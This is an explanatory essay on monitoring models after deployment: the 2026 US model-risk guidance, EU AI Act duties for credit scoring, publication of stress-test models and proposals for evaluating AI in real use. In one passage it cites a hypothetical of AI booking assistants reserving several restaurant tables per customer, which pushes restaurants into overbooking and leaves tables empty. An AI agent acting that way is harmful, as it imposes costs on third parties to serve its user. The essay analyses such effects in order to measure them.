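US regulators rewrote their guidance on these choices in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, in force since 2011, and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the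 law firm Orrick.

The new guidance describes good practice as checking a model before its first use, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and watching for changes in products, clients, data and markets. If the model's performance gets worse, the bank may need an overlay, an adjustment or a new model. A bank should also consider whether several of its models share the same data or assumptions. That check could reveal that its mortgage and credit-card models both treat a salaried job as safe, but it would not show that every other bank's models do the same.

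The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers default models that use ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover a chatbot that summarises applicants' bank statements for a loan officer. The agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of such systems "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

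The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for credit scoring do not apply yet. The Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, as the trade body Leaseurope explains. Some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision can be exempt. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *High-risk AI systems*, so most credit scores would presumably remain high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

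Article 72 of the Act will then require the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Springlex, 2024). A bank that builds its own scoring system would be the provider. If it buys one, the vendor has this duty but may depend on the bank for repayment data.

Neither the US guidance nor these monitoring duties require a lender to measure how its own decisions change defaults. The AI Act comes closer to the problem in an explanatory passage, which says that monitoring should help providers deal with risks from systems that keep learning after release. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of such systems to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But that provision is about bias, and a bank that refits its model once a year could argue that the model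 does not keep learning.

The gap matters because a model can pass ordinary monitoring even when acting on its predictions causes harm. The lender whose interest rates doubled its default rate to 4% would pass because it had also predicted 4%. A bank that prevented defaults by helping borrowers might conclude that its predicted default probabilities were too high, lower them and offer less help, causing defaults to rise again. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking banks to record how they responded to each prediction and, for their most consequential decisions, to vary the response at random for a few customers.

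### Whether to publish stress-test models

Supervisors also rely on models, and they disagree with some critics about how much of those models to reveal. The Federal Reserve has proposed publishing the models behind its annual stress test and inviting comments on them. It is keeping banks' current capital requirements until 2027 so that it can consider the comments first. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would allow it to correct any deficiencies and make the models fairer and more transparent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

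The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records that one commenter could not reproduce the Federal Reserve's projections of output, inflation and other variables from the published documentation. Outsiders who cannot reproduce a model's results will also have trouble finding its mistakes.

Critics of publication worry that banks will exploit the model's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published model expects a 3% loss on every mortgage in a severe scenario, but in an AI shock mortgages to office workers would lose 6% and other mortgages 2%. If office workers' loans are slightly more profitable, a bank that knows the model has a reason to increase them from 50% to 80% of its mortgages. Its losses in the shock would rise from 4% to 5.2%, while the model's estimate would stay at 3%. Banks might also copy the supervisor's model instead of building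 their own, which would be a form of crowding. The Federal Reserve long gave similar reasons for withholding some details of its models.

Published models can also go out of date, as OFHEO's did when it kept the same parameters until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collapsed. But a supervisor could publish a model and still refit it, by announcing in advance that it will do so every year and publish the new parameters. This would do less to prevent gaming, since banks would also see each year's errors. To detect gaming, supervisors could look for loans that pay unusually high interest given their modelled losses, because investors may be charging for a risk the model leaves out. Publication with compulsory refitting seems better than secrecy, provided supervisors also check how banks' loan books change in response.

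### Why test scores go out of date

A default model predicts one kind of event, but people use a chatbot or coding agent for many different tasks, and developers cannot know all of them before release. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a two-week trial of a coding agent covers routine debugging, but after release people start using the agent to move whole programs from one system to another.

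Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of debugging tasks and 8% of these larger ones. If the larger tasks are 5% of its work, its overall error rate is 1.35%. If they grow to 40%, the rate rises to 3.8%, although the agent has not changed. A developer that had tested both kinds of task could predict this increase by reweighting its results, as Wang does for changes in a lender's mix of borrowers. If the trial included only debugging, collecting more data from it would not reveal the 8% error rate on larger tasks.

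The people using a system also change. Some learn to give it better instructions, while others have a bad first experience and never return, even after it improves.

Other people and companies may also react to the system. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine AI assistants that make several restaurant bookings for each customer to guarantee a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are officially full end up with empty tables. A single assistant tested against an unchanging booking website would have scored highly.

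Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past data, the stronger the incentive for others to change their behaviour, which destroys the pattern. This is close to the Lucas critique, with an AI system in place of a government policy. The argument is theoretical, and they accept that the effect may be small for weak systems. The strength of the reaction has to be measured, as in lending.

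### Safer systems and riskier use

Users may also respond to a safer system by taking more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later studies of professional stock-car racing found particularly strong evidence of risk compensation.

The same could happen with AI if people check its work less often. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 2% of its answers, and its users check 90% of the answers and catch every serious error in those. Serious errors then get through in 0.2% of answers. A new version halves the assistant's error rate to 1%.

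| Share of answers users check | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 90%, as before | 0.10% |
| 85% | 0.15% |
| 80% | 0.20% |
| 70% | 0.30% |

If users check only 70% of the new version's answers, more errors get through than before, even though the system makes half as many. A test before release would measure the fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% but not the change in checking.

Developers can respond in the same way. If a training method makes models more reliable, a company may feel comfortable releasing a more capable and potentially more dangerous one. Neither response is inevitable, and even in driving, riskier behavior may offset only part of the safety gain. The example is only a reason to measure what users do with a safer system before assuming that the users are safer.

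### Three proposals for testing AI in use

Several groups proposed ways to do this in 2026. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a programme called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). It would recruit thousands of people to do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems in an online test environment, and record whether they used the AI, overrode it, worked around it or gave up. It would also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks to measure how far automated tests differ from human use.

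FRAME could detect people checking less carefully if it gave similar people two versions of a system. But it recreates workplaces inside its test environment to protect private data, so participants would not face their usual deadlines, bosses and customers. Competitors and employers also would not react to what happened there.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related process that starts by asking the people affected what they want to know. Its six stages run from defining their concerns, through designing and running a test, to continuous monitoring. In an invented example, a school worries that teachers will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators turn this worry into a measure, such as how often teachers review the quizzes the chatbot writes, and then track students' results. The process could measure effects that a standard test leaves out, but Schwartz and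 colleagues acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than automated testing.

The third proposal is more statistical. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) want auditors to set limits on a system's behaviour and continually estimate the risk that the system is breaking them. They note that true outcomes may arrive late or never, the same difficulty lenders have with defaults.

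The choice of limit can matter more than the statistics used to check it. For example, US courts have used software called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 10% of those labelled low-risk do. If half of the first group reoffends overall, the software must have labelled 80% of its members high-risk, including 64% of those who did not reoffend. If a fifth of the second group reoffends, the corresponding figures are 20% and 10%. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of fairness to require before testing whether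 the system meets it.

Some of the statistical tools that Vadlamani and colleagues recommend build on conformal prediction, and the method they highlight is for data that no longer resemble the past. Such tools would still face a limit that Mahrous and Di Pietro proved. When people respond strongly enough to a system, a guarantee that holds for every possible population requires ranges too wide to be useful.

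| Proposal | What it measures | Whether anyone has tried it | People who never use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAME | How recruited participants use, adapt or abandon AI on realistic tasks | A plan without trial results | Discusses them, but collects data from participants |
| CIRCLE | Effects that people in a particular setting care about | Illustrated with an invented classroom | Would recruit non-users and give their answers more weight |
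| Auditing in the wild | Risk that a system in use breaks a set limit | Researchers have used some of the tools, including on COMPAS; the full programme is a proposal | Includes audits of large-scale social effects as a category |

None of the three has yet shown that it can measure effects on people who never use a system. CIRCLE goes furthest, but giving non-users' answers more weight corrects only for having recruited too few of them. The weighting does not show how non-users' lives would differ if nobody else used AI. For example, an accountant who loses clients to an AI service might report that her income fell. To estimate how much of the fall the service caused, evaluators would need to compare her with similar accountants in places where the service was unavailable.

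Data from routine monitoring won't necessarily fill this gap. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars to show why. US companies report certain crashes to a national regulator, but a company whose cars drive more miles, or on harder roads, will tend to report more crashes even if its software is better. A fair comparison requires crash rates per mile under similar driving conditions. The same caution applies to the records that credit-scoring providers will have to keep under the AI Act, because a lender with a higher default rate may serve riskier applicants.

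### Evaluating deployment as an intervention

Schwartz and Waters want evaluators to treat a system's deployment as an intervention, like a new drug in a medical trial, instead of scoring the system in isolation. For a lender, evaluators would measure how many more or fewer people default because the lender uses a model, rather than how accurately the model predicts default. Trivedi and colleagues add that a new AI system can change everyone's incentives, so an evaluation should let other people and systems adapt.

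Evaluation after release does not necessarily require new methods. Technology companies already use controlled rollouts, releasing a change to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest. Chou and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, disagree about whether AI needs anything fundamentally different. Existing tools can still catch many unexpected failures. Companies can set limits on important harms and stop a release if the new system exceeds them.

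Companies can use statistical tests designed for continuous monitoring. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time if a company checks the accumulating data ten times and stops at the first alarm. Anytime-valid tests keep the rate at 5% however often the company checks. A bank that reviews arrears every month could use the same method.

One argument for new methods is that AI output varies so much. Evaluators may be able to tell from a rise in complaints that something is wrong with a chatbot's answers, but not what, so they may need to read conversations and interview users. Chou and colleagues also warn that every extra measure makes the results harder to interpret, and want each one to have a clear role in a decision. FRAME has six families of indicators and, by that standard, will have to specify which decision each one would change.

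Existing tools look adequate for failures that appear quickly among a system's own users, but slow effects are harder to detect. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who gradually lose the ability to read scans without AI and so stop catching its errors. A two-week rollout would be too short to reveal this loss of skill. A longer-lasting holdout group, which Chou and colleagues recommend for measuring cumulative effects, could reveal it. But the comparison would not show an effect that also reached the holdout group, such as hospitals training fewer radiologists because they expected AI to do the work.
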